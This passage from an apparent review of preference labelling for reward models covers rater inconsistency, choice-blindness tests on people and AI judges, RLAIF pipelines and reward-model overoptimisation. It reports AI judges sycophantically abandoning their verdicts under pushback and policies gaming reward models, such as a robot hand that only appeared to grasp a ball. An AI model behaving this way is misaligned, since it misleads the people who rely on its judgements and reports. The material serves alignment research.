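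Verdicts flip easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels. The same filter would change fewer verdicts on a more typical set of prompts, which would have more clear-cut cases. The changed verdicts also aren't necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they say it remains an open question whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves one.

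Engineers couldn't easily screen for these raters in advance either. Age, education, politics, personality measures and experience of online abuse explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. The ratios also varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

### Inattention and richer noise models

The simplest objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear items, and that they depend on the wording and type of content. Passing an attention check doesn't rule out a later lapse. The dependence on wording is good evidence, at least for the reactor prompts, because random lapses would not lower the average for one version. The dependence on type of content is weaker evidence because it relies partly on the researchers' own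 classification of 44 cases.

Another objection is that a better statistical model could handle the problem, for example by giving each rater their own error rate or each item its own level of difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but say they blur an important distinction. A model can reasonably treat someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time as having a weak preference for A, but it would also fit a number to the choices of someone who has no opinion or who responds to the order of the answers. They add that standard models assume errors scatter evenly around the truth, whereas the errors they found leaned towards leniency. A model with a leniency setting for each rater could account for this. But a statistical model can't fix a confusing question, which has to be reworded, so their point about different remedies still holds.

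Repeating items could separate some of these cases, but it takes many repeats. A person who chooses A 75% of the time will repeat their own choice on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 120 repeated pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and say 15–20 repeats per person are enough. With 20 repeats, the random error is about 11 percentage points, so only the worst raters would stand out.

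Their answer to the objection about cost is more convincing. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents a rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 cost and gives 100 repeats per person, for a random error of about five points. For important datasets, they also suggest rewording 10–15% of the items and giving each version to different annotators. This requires little beyond the time needed to write the variants, and it is the only one of these checks that would catch the problem with the reactor prompts.

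### Swapping a rater's choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, deliberately created contradictions, using a method from a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues. Johansson's team asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other one and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the switches as they happened, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

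Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's public dataset. For each pair, participants read the conversation, saw the two replies side by side and clicked on the one they thought was better. In ten of the 20 trials, Wu then showed them a single reply, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked why they had chosen it. In four of those ten, it was the reply they had rejected. The page did not label the reply A or B or show the other one.

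Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and did not comment on the other 91%. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation that used the planet Venus to show why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, the same person praised a reply as specific and accurate, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

The 91% figure counts people who didn't object, including some who had noticed the swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant's written reason explicitly said that the reply shown wasn't the one they had picked. Nine people who never said so described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed that the website had made a mistake, or that complaining would delay their payment.

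### Poor memory or an unstable preference?

A rater who fails to notice a swap may still have a stable preference. They could prefer reply A every time they compared it with reply B and still forget, a moment later, which one they had clicked. If asked to defend B, they would look for something good about it, and most replies have some merit. A rater who chose almost at random could also notice the swap if they happened to remember a phrase. The procedure tests memory, attention and willingness to object, which need not depend on how stable the preference is.

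The written reasons suggest that many preferences did survive the swap. Wu had language models trace each reason to one reply or the other, and checked the results by hand:

| What the reason described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The reply the participant had originally chosen, without an objection | 34.5% |
| The swapped reply | 21% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |
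| The swap itself | 9% |

When participants missed the swap and gave a reason that pointed to one reply, 62% of the reasons pointed to the original choice. Those participants seem to have written from memory about the reply they liked, without looking closely at the page. The 21% who defended the swapped reply are a better example of choice blindness, but even they might have made their original choice again.

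Wu argues that the distinction doesn't matter for training, because a rating platform records the rater's choice but not the rater's doubts. But nobody swaps replies in ordinary rating work, so the platform records the choice the rater actually made. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that 91% of labels, or any other share, are wrong. Its more relevant finding may be that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of these choices were close or depended on who was choosing.

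Earlier research gives some reason to think a swap can change a preference. Wu cites experiments in which falsely telling people which face they had chosen influenced their later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to a political question shifted how they intended to vote. The chatbot experiment didn't include a second choice, and Wu lists retesting as future work.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest of this kind. Participants compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one of the replies drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged a total of 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same reply in 68% of them. They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first called a reply much better,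 but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better.

A second rating of "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, so some of these people had softened their preference without reversing it. The numbers are also too small to establish the gap between strong and slight preferences. If every change was a mistake, 68% agreement implies that each rating had about a 20% chance of being wrong. That estimate is more useful for training a reward model than the share of unnoticed swaps, and it comes from people judging answers to their own questions.

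### The same trick on AI judges

Engineers who worry about human raters might replace them with language models, so Wu ran a parallel test on fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices. Wu then told the model that it had preferred the reply it had actually rejected, and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. This test was easier than the human one, because the model's original choice and explanation were still in the conversation.

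Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had given only the letter of their choice. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of false statements, up from 1.5%, and Wu concludes that models detect a swap by matching text and do not monitor their own preferences. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six still caught nearly every false statement, so the conclusion doesn't hold for all of them. Unlike human participants, the models also had a record of their choice, because the letter remained in the conversation. A model that accepted the swap had overlooked or overridden that record.

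Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but called the other reply much better and suggested reconsidering, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. Giving in to a user's opinion is known as sycophancy. It matters less if the engineer's program collects a single verdict, as is usual, but it could spoil procedures where AI judges debate or review each other's verdicts.

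Wu also found that models accepted a swap more readily when their original preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak when the model had disagreed with the human label, which isn't a direct measure of strength because a model can confidently disagree with a person.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In the last experiments, Wu tested how much damage undetected errors would do. Wu randomly reversed up to half the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Wu then measured each model's reward margin, the average gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected replies in a separate test set. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 32.6% halved it for a model with two billion.

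Accuracy changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The formula for random flips predicts much the same pattern. For a pair on which people split 80 to 20, it predicts that the margin will halve when 22% of labels are reversed, which is between Wu's two results. A smaller margin may therefore mean only that the reward model has correctly learned how unreliable the labels are.

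Reversing labels shrank the margin and also made the reward model worse at picking answers, as Wu showed with a best-of-N test, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each corrupted reward model to pick one, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking fell as more labels were reversed, from 0.335 points with none reversed to about zero with half reversed. A smaller margin alone can't explain this decline, because halving every score would leave the same answer on top.

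The order of the scores must therefore have changed more than accuracy implied. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller reward model disagreed with the one trained on the original labels on 11% of test pairs, but it got nearly as many of those pairs newly right as newly wrong. Some disagreement would appear between any two training runs. With 50% reversed, the labels contained no information, so the reward model relied on superficial features, and its ranking of replies had a correlation of 0.39 with their length.

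Every corrupted reward model also gave its selected answers higher scores as N grew, including the one trained on pure noise. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, though it is mathematically guaranteed, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the first. Engineers therefore can't take a rising score as evidence that the answers are improving. The test's judge was trained on Anthropic's original labels, so the test measured how far the choices departed from those labels rather than whether people would have liked the answers less.

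Wu then reversed 30% of the labels again, this time choosing which ones. Reversing the pairs with the widest margins left most of the signal intact, while reversing those with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller reward model disagreed with the uncorrupted one on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when it trained on noise. The robot that learned to run also failed when the errors fell on pairs with nearly equal predicted scores.

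This result is worrying because people contradict themselves most on close pairs. But Wu reversed the label on every close pair in the group, whereas a person who can't decide between two replies will still pick the better one about half the time. Undecided raters would have to guess on 60% of all pairs to produce as many wrong labels. Even then, their errors would partly cancel out, while Wu's reversed labels consistently train the model to prefer the worse reply.

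### Which tasks give stable judgements?

The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* look far steadier than those in PRISM. Eight people scored pairs of replies for similarity on a five-point scale, and each rated three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the replies in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no repeated score moved by more than one point.

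Part of the contrast comes from the thresholds. One step on a five-point scale is a quarter of its range, or 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100, so the 15-point rule would count every one-step change as inconsistent. That gives rates of 21% to 33%, compared with the 20% and 36% that Ghafouri and colleagues found. Their guidelines treat a one-step change on a five-point scale as consistent, so the same raters could count as consistent or inconsistent depending on the scale they used.

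The absence of wild swings is more informative, but it doesn't show that they never happen. The study had only 72 repeated scores, while PRISM has more than 68,000 scores among which an extreme case could appear. If 3% of repeated judgements swung wildly, a study of this size would still find none about one time in nine.

The task itself probably helped raters score consistently. They can check similarity on the screen, and the instructions defined each point on the scale, gave three worked examples, and told them to ignore which reply was better. A person choosing the better reply has to decide what "better" means and how much each quality counts, and may decide differently three days later. However, the similarity raters saw their repeats in the same round, so some may have remembered their earlier scores.

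Preferences seem most stable when one option is clearly ahead or when the item belongs at the end of the scale, as with the Goldman Sachs prompts. They are less stable when two considerations conflict or when the rater doesn't know enough to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking separately about accuracy, completeness and clarity, letting people answer "unsure", and, for routine replies such as greetings, replacing the slider with a choice between acceptable and unacceptable.

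Engineers can also keep only the judgements that people are likely to repeat. In the study of ChatGPT users, the reward model predicted 72.8% of the choices on 291 pairs with a clear preference. If people repeat such choices 74% of the time because each choice has a 15% chance of being a slip, even a perfect predictor would match only 85% of them. But dropping slight preferences also removes comparisons between good answers and slightly better ones, and those comparisons matter more as models improve.

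Pooling many raters can also give a stable result when individuals are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports how people compared replies that placed advertisements differently. When the researchers repeatedly split the ratings into random halves, the preferences estimated from each half had a reliability of 0.975 if the replies labelled the advertisement and 0.966 if they didn't. Pooled ratings can be this reliable even when individual ratings aren't. If any two people's scores correlate at only 0.2, the averages of two groups of 100 will correlate at 0.96.

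But a high split-half figure shows only that a similar group of people would give the same average answer to the same question. Each reactor prompt had about 90 raters, enough to make both averages fairly precise, yet they were still 15 points apart.

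## Combining a few human labels with AI raters

An engineer who can't afford enough careful human ratings can use a language model to produce the rest. The engineer gives the model two answers and the instructions a person would get, and the model picks the better answer. Unlike the surrogates described so far, this AI rater needs no earlier ratings for the task, but it applies a general standard that may differ from what the engineer's users want. Researchers call training on such labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Lambert describes it as a way to replace human ratings or add to them, and notes that the same kind of AI judge later became a common way to evaluate models.

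### What an AI label costs and what it can replace

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and human labels directly, using Google's PaLM 2 language models. The researchers prompted the AI rater to explain which answer was better, then used the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as its rating. They ran each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, because language models tend to favour one position.

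An AI label cost an estimated 6 cents, based on GPT-4's prices at the time, and a human label cost an estimated 67 cents, based on Google's annotation rates. These estimates leave out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI rater.

The researchers then trained one policy on each kind of label and had people judge the results:

| Task | Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
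| Summaries | Preferred to the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons on the first two tasks, people liked the two policies about equally. For summaries, adding AI labels to the human labels did not improve results.

Lee and colleagues report that the AI rater agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, and they compare this with 73–77% agreement among people. The comparison probably favors the AI, because they kept only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident. Agreement also depended on model size, falling to 63% for the smallest PaLM 2.

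A reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than one trained on human labels (74% versus 79% for summaries, and 68% versus 76% for helpful dialogue), but the resulting policies were about equally good. In another test, a better prompt for the AI rater lowered the reward model's accuracy from 78% to 74%, but people preferred the resulting policy in 59% of comparisons. Accuracy on held-out human labels therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a reward model will train a policy.

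### Simulated raters that needed noise

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses AI raters to let researchers test training methods without paying people each time. A thousand human comparisons cost $300, while a thousand simulated ones cost $12 for evaluation and $6 for training.

GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth crowdworker did (66%). But GPT-4 mostly repeated its own mistakes, while people's mistakes varied. A single GPT-4 rating differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 ratings only 10% of the time, whereas a single human rating differed from the majority of three other human ratings about 35% of the time.

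This changed the outcome of training. With human ratings, training a policy against the reward model eventually made its answers worse. The decline didn't appear with the single GPT-4 prompt, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that training could safely go on much longer. To reproduce the decline, Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts, then reversed 25% of the labels at random.

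The noisy simulator ranked eleven systems in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but its labels were poor training data. Human judges preferred the policy trained on them to a reference model in 43% of comparisons, down from 44% before this training. The figure was 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% with human labels. Simulating people requires realistic noise, but a consistent rater is better for producing training labels, as long as its consistent mistakes are tolerable.

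### Steering AI labels with verified ones

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used people to correct and guide AI raters on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contained prompts or answers written by language models, and label quality varied widely.

The researchers kept two sets of checked labels. People verified the gold set, used mainly to test the reward model, and language models labelled the silver set, used to train it. Before anyone judged a pair, a language model wrote notes on the type of task, whether the question was objective or controversial, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators could correct these notes and use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final judgement themselves.

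Starting from an existing set of 80,000 pairs, the team repeated this loop eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
2. Find the gold pairs it gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieve similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
3. Have several language models relabel the retrieved pairs. Their prompt includes similar gold pairs, with the human verdicts, as examples.
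4. Add the new AI labels to the silver set and new human labels to the gold set.

The number of similar pairs the program retrieves in step 2 depends on the probability *p* that the reward model gives to the human verdict. If *p* is 0.5 or less, the program retrieves eight. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, which is four pairs when *p* is 0.6 and one when *p* is 0.9. Most new labels therefore cover the kinds of question on which the reward model does badly.

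This first stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage sorted the remaining tens of millions without further human work. The program kept a label if the reward model favoured the recorded choice. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The team also trained a separate reward model on the gold set alone. A second filter kept only pairs whose original label agreed with this gold model and with either the AI judges or the main reward model.

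The final training set had 26 million pairs. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on it averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. Reversing many of the discarded labels and adding them back raised the new model's average to 88.6, though Liu and colleagues warn that they didn't check these reversed labels thoroughly.

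### How much the people contributed

Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and possibly far fewer. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000–3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000–120,000 in total. At the reported cost of 10 to 70 cents a pair, those labels would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

Several experiments suggest that this small share mattered a great deal. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the starting reward model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. The researchers also repeated the eight rounds with AI labelling and reward-model filtering but no human-verified examples. The table shows average benchmark scores after the last round:

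| Curation | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels reversed and kept |
|---|---|---|
| AI with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| AI without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Training on the same data without curation gave a score of 72.2. Reversing suspect labels raised the score by four points when people had guided the process but barely helped when they hadn't, presumably because the unguided process was worse at finding wrong labels.

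However, people added little without help. In a test of the first round, the starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. Adding the AI-written notes raised it to 72.1, and adding search engines and AI assistants raised it to 74.2. The three versions used different pairs, and reward models trained on those subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels may be chance. The human curation that Liu and colleagues describe is the work of people with AI tools and detailed instructions.

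### What the labels were checked against

The researchers also relabelled the gold set in four ways and measured how often each matched the original human labels:

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

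These figures measure agreement with the gold set, which is not the same as accuracy. The gold labels came from people who could use AI tools, so a method that also combines people and AI has an advantage over people working alone. The examples add to that advantage because they come from the gold set. If its annotators tended to favour longer answers, the AI raters would learn that preference from the examples, and agreement would rise.

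The gold set also underrepresents hard cases. Annotators prioritized pairs marked as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded those they couldn't decide. Still, people without AI tools matched the gold labels on only 76% of subjective pairs, so many of the remaining labels were open to dispute.

A check on the second stage gives better evidence because it sampled the bulk data. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and with 92% of those they had reversed. With two older reward models, the figures were 71% and 60%. If the 86% applied to all 26 million pairs, people would still dispute about 3.6 million labels. On held-out human comparisons, the finished reward model matched people's choices 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

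Annotators in this system also had to follow written criteria for each pair, which held them to one standard and, Liu and colleagues say, may have suppressed minority preferences. When the researchers mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn superficial cues such as formatting.

### Sending people only the doubtful pairs

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with an AI label on every pair and use people to correct the labels most likely to be wrong. To find them, they train a reward model on the AI labels and calculate, for each pair,

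gap = score of the answer the AI chose − score of the answer it rejected.

They then sort the pairs from the widest positive gap to the most negative. The resulting curve drops steeply, flattens out in the middle and drops steeply again, and the program uses the two bends to divide it:

- Before the first bend, which they call the elbow, the gap is wide and the AI label is probably right.
- Between the bends, the reward model has only a weak preference.
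- After the second bend, the knee, the gap is small or negative and the AI label is often wrong.

The program also marks a reflection point, where the gap is the same size as at the elbow but negative. If the elbow is at +2, the reflection point is at −2. Labels beyond the reflection point contradict the reward model so strongly that the program reverses them without human review. People start labelling at the reflection point.

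The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that seem most likely to be correct. The program leaves out some pairs just before the knee of the curve, where errors are more common. It then draws a new curve and selects new pairs for people to label. Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest.

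On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, human labels on 6% of the pairs (roughly 10,000) raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On OpenAI's summaries, human labels on 7% of the pairs (roughly 6,500) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Five rounds without any human labels produced almost no improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as the judge, rated answers from policies trained on the combined human and AI labels slightly higher than answers from policies trained on the full set of human labels.

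However, no new human raters took part. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels that differed from its predictions, which were 25% of Anthropic's and 20% of OpenAI's. The program looked up each "human" answer in this altered dataset. Xu and colleagues also treated the altered labels as the correct answers in all their experiments, including the comparison with full human labelling.

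They made this change because human labels tend to be wrong more often on the hard pairs that their method selects, much as raters made more mistakes on closely matched robot clips. Suppose the AI rater is wrong on half the selected pairs. Perfect human labels would fix all these errors, but raters who are wrong on 40% of such pairs would reduce the error rate only from 50% to 40%. The method would then repeat each of the raters' mistakes four times in training.

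Reversing the labels may have corrected real mistakes, since policies trained on the changed data did better than those trained on the original. But it also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict, which is what the experiment measured. The 6–7% is therefore the share needed to recover cleaned-up labels. Ordinary raters would probably have to label more pairs, or label each pair several times.

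The method also has trouble finding errors that the AI makes consistently. If the AI rater always prefers a polished falsehood to an honest "I don't know", the reward model will learn that preference and give the false answer a much higher score. The pair then lands before the elbow, among the labels that look safest. Xu and colleagues check that region by asking people about a small sample, less than 0.1% of the data. The Skywork loop is more likely to catch such errors because it starts from human verdicts, so a confident mistake on a gold pair still counts as a mistake and leads the program to similar cases. This works only if the gold set contains an example of the problem and its annotators judged it correctly.

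### Agreeing with people without being right

AI and human raters also tend to have trouble with the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated the text labelling from 14 political-science studies, using 100 texts from each. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 language models labelled the texts independently, and 165 crowdworkers labelled smaller samples.

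In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the researchers' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the recent models did.

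The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that people disagreed on. In the first group of studies, the chance that two randomly drawn model labels differed was 7.5% when the people were unanimous and 25% when they were split. Clearer instructions for one study raised agreement among the people from 0.27 to 0.64 and helped most of the recent models, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

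Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that a human label shouldn't automatically take precedence over a conflicting AI label. The human benchmark was modest, since the three students had no training for the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also helped write the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow. The tasks were classifications, such as whether a text discusses taxes, so the results may not carry over to choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

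Even perfect human-level agreement wouldn't show that an AI rater is accurate. Suppose 70% of pairs are easy and everyone gets them right. In the other 30%, the worse answer sounds more convincing, and it fools people two times out of three. Consider one AI rater that it always fools and another that it never fools:

| Rater | Correct labels | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 80% | 87% (with another person) |
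| AI rater that is always fooled | 70% | 90% |
| AI rater that is never fooled | 100% | 80% |

The least accurate rater agrees with people most because it shares their mistakes, and the perfect rater agrees with them least. When an answer can be checked, as with a sum or a piece of code, engineers can test accuracy directly. They can't do this for matters of taste, where agreement with the people whose taste matters is closer to the real goal.

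### Mistakes that AI raters share

Using several AI raters helps less than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models and found an average of 0.39. The correction used earlier for raters who share working conditions gives

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would equal only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case in about 1,000. Half of these joint errors came from models wrongly choosing the label "contradiction".

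*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten openly available models, whose votes together were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Choosing models from different families, or changing the prompt or the training seed, did not eliminate the shared errors. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. Asking the judges to reconsider isn't a safe fix either, since some models, when their choice is swapped for another, accept the new one as their own.

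Human errors aren't fully independent, because some items are hard for everyone. But in OpenAI's summary data, taking the majority of three labellers instead of one labeller's judgement raised agreement with the researchers about as much as independent errors would predict. A fair comparison would calculate the effective number of votes for people and models on the same items. If a panel of models shares a bias, a few human labels may help more than another ten models.

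### Measuring the bias and dividing the work

A small random sample of human labels can correct the bias in an AI rater's average. Suppose an AI rater labels 100,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 70% of them. On a random 1,000 of those pairs, the AI picks the longer answer 71% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. The AI's bias towards length is therefore about 16 points, and the best estimate of how often people would pick the longer answer across the whole set is 70 − 16, or 54%.

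The sample has to be random, or the engineer has to know each pair's chance of selection and weight the pair accordingly. Labels chosen because they looked doubtful, as in RLTHF, can't be averaged this way, since the AI rater does worse on them than on the rest. An engineer who uses people mainly to correct doubtful pairs should keep part of the budget for labeling a random sample.

The correction fixes the average but doesn't show which individual labels are wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) addresses the harder problem of training on a small human-labelled set and a larger AI-labelled one. It defines bias as any difference between the probability that the AI prefers an answer and the probability that a person does. An AI rater that always picks the majority's favourite is therefore biased if 40% of people prefer the other answer.

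*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide whether a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert should label each item. It sets the two uncertainty cut-offs to keep the overall error rate below a chosen limit with high probability, and reports cutting annotation costs by 79%. Because the limit applies only to the overall rate, errors can still cluster in one kind of item, such as questions where a minority of users wants something different.

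*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) addresses that problem by having people label comparisons chosen to help the final labels represent different groups. AI raters label the rest. The paper also describes an earlier method, HyPER, which predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks the mixture with the best predicted performance. HyPER's tests covered reward models and choosing the best of several answers, but not policies trained on the mixed labels.

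## When a surrogate is optimised too hard

A reward model can predict people's choices well on ordinary answers and still be a poor guide to the answers it scores highest. Suppose its score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The errors cancel out over a random sample but not among the top scorers, because an overrated answer is more likely to reach the top than an underrated one. Training a policy to get high scores therefore favours answers the reward model overrates as well as good answers.

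Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. If quality and score are both measured from their averages,

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, quality accounts for 1 / 1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then expected to be 2.4 points better than average and overrated by 0.6 points.

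In this simple case, more optimisation still improves answers, but by less than the scores indicate. If quality falls, something else has gone wrong, most likely because the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers people rated. If raters compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one, the reward model may give its highest score to 2,000 words of padding. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which the reward model had learned to score apologies highly.

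### A large model in place of people

Measuring this decline with people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the rater. This "gold" model, a six-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer always marked as better. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

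They optimised in two ways: best-of-N selection, which only picks among the policy's answers, and reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself.

To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For each answer, it takes the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become, then averages this over the answers the optimised policy gives. The unit is the nat. For best-of-N selection there is a simple formula:

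KL = ln N − (N − 1) / N.

With N at 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats, which means that the selected answers are typically about 24 times likelier than before (e^3.2). The fitted curves use the square root of KL, called d, which here is 1.78:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting policy's average score is set to zero. Roughly, α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The first curve peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance.

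The table shows the best-of-N curve for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| N | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at an N of about 150. The small reward model's own score would keep rising through the last row of the table.

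Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at N = 60,000. KL is less useful for comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

The averages are smoother than the individual cases. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model picked "A sponge" from ten answers, a description of a tornado from 100, and a pothole from 30,000. It scored the tornado answer at 0.90, while the gold model scored it at −0.34.

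### What moved the peak

Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data helped too, though the pattern was less regular. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, whatever their size. More comparisons than that raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Using four times as many different comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons was no better than training once.

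Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with six billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

### What the gold model leaves out

A gold model isn't subject to fatigue or shifting standards, and in this experiment its labels contained no random errors. The curves therefore measure only how far a reward model departs from its labels, and leave out any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. The labels in that case recorded the raters' mistaken belief that it had grasped the ball.

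The gold model also made mistakes. It scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, although most people would say the riddle's answer is a sponge. The gold model and the small ones all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that a person wouldn't make. Gao and colleagues also expected the curves to stop holding if policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

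Human labellers' preferences had nevertheless shown the same rise and fall two years earlier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different penalties for moving away from the starting policy, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

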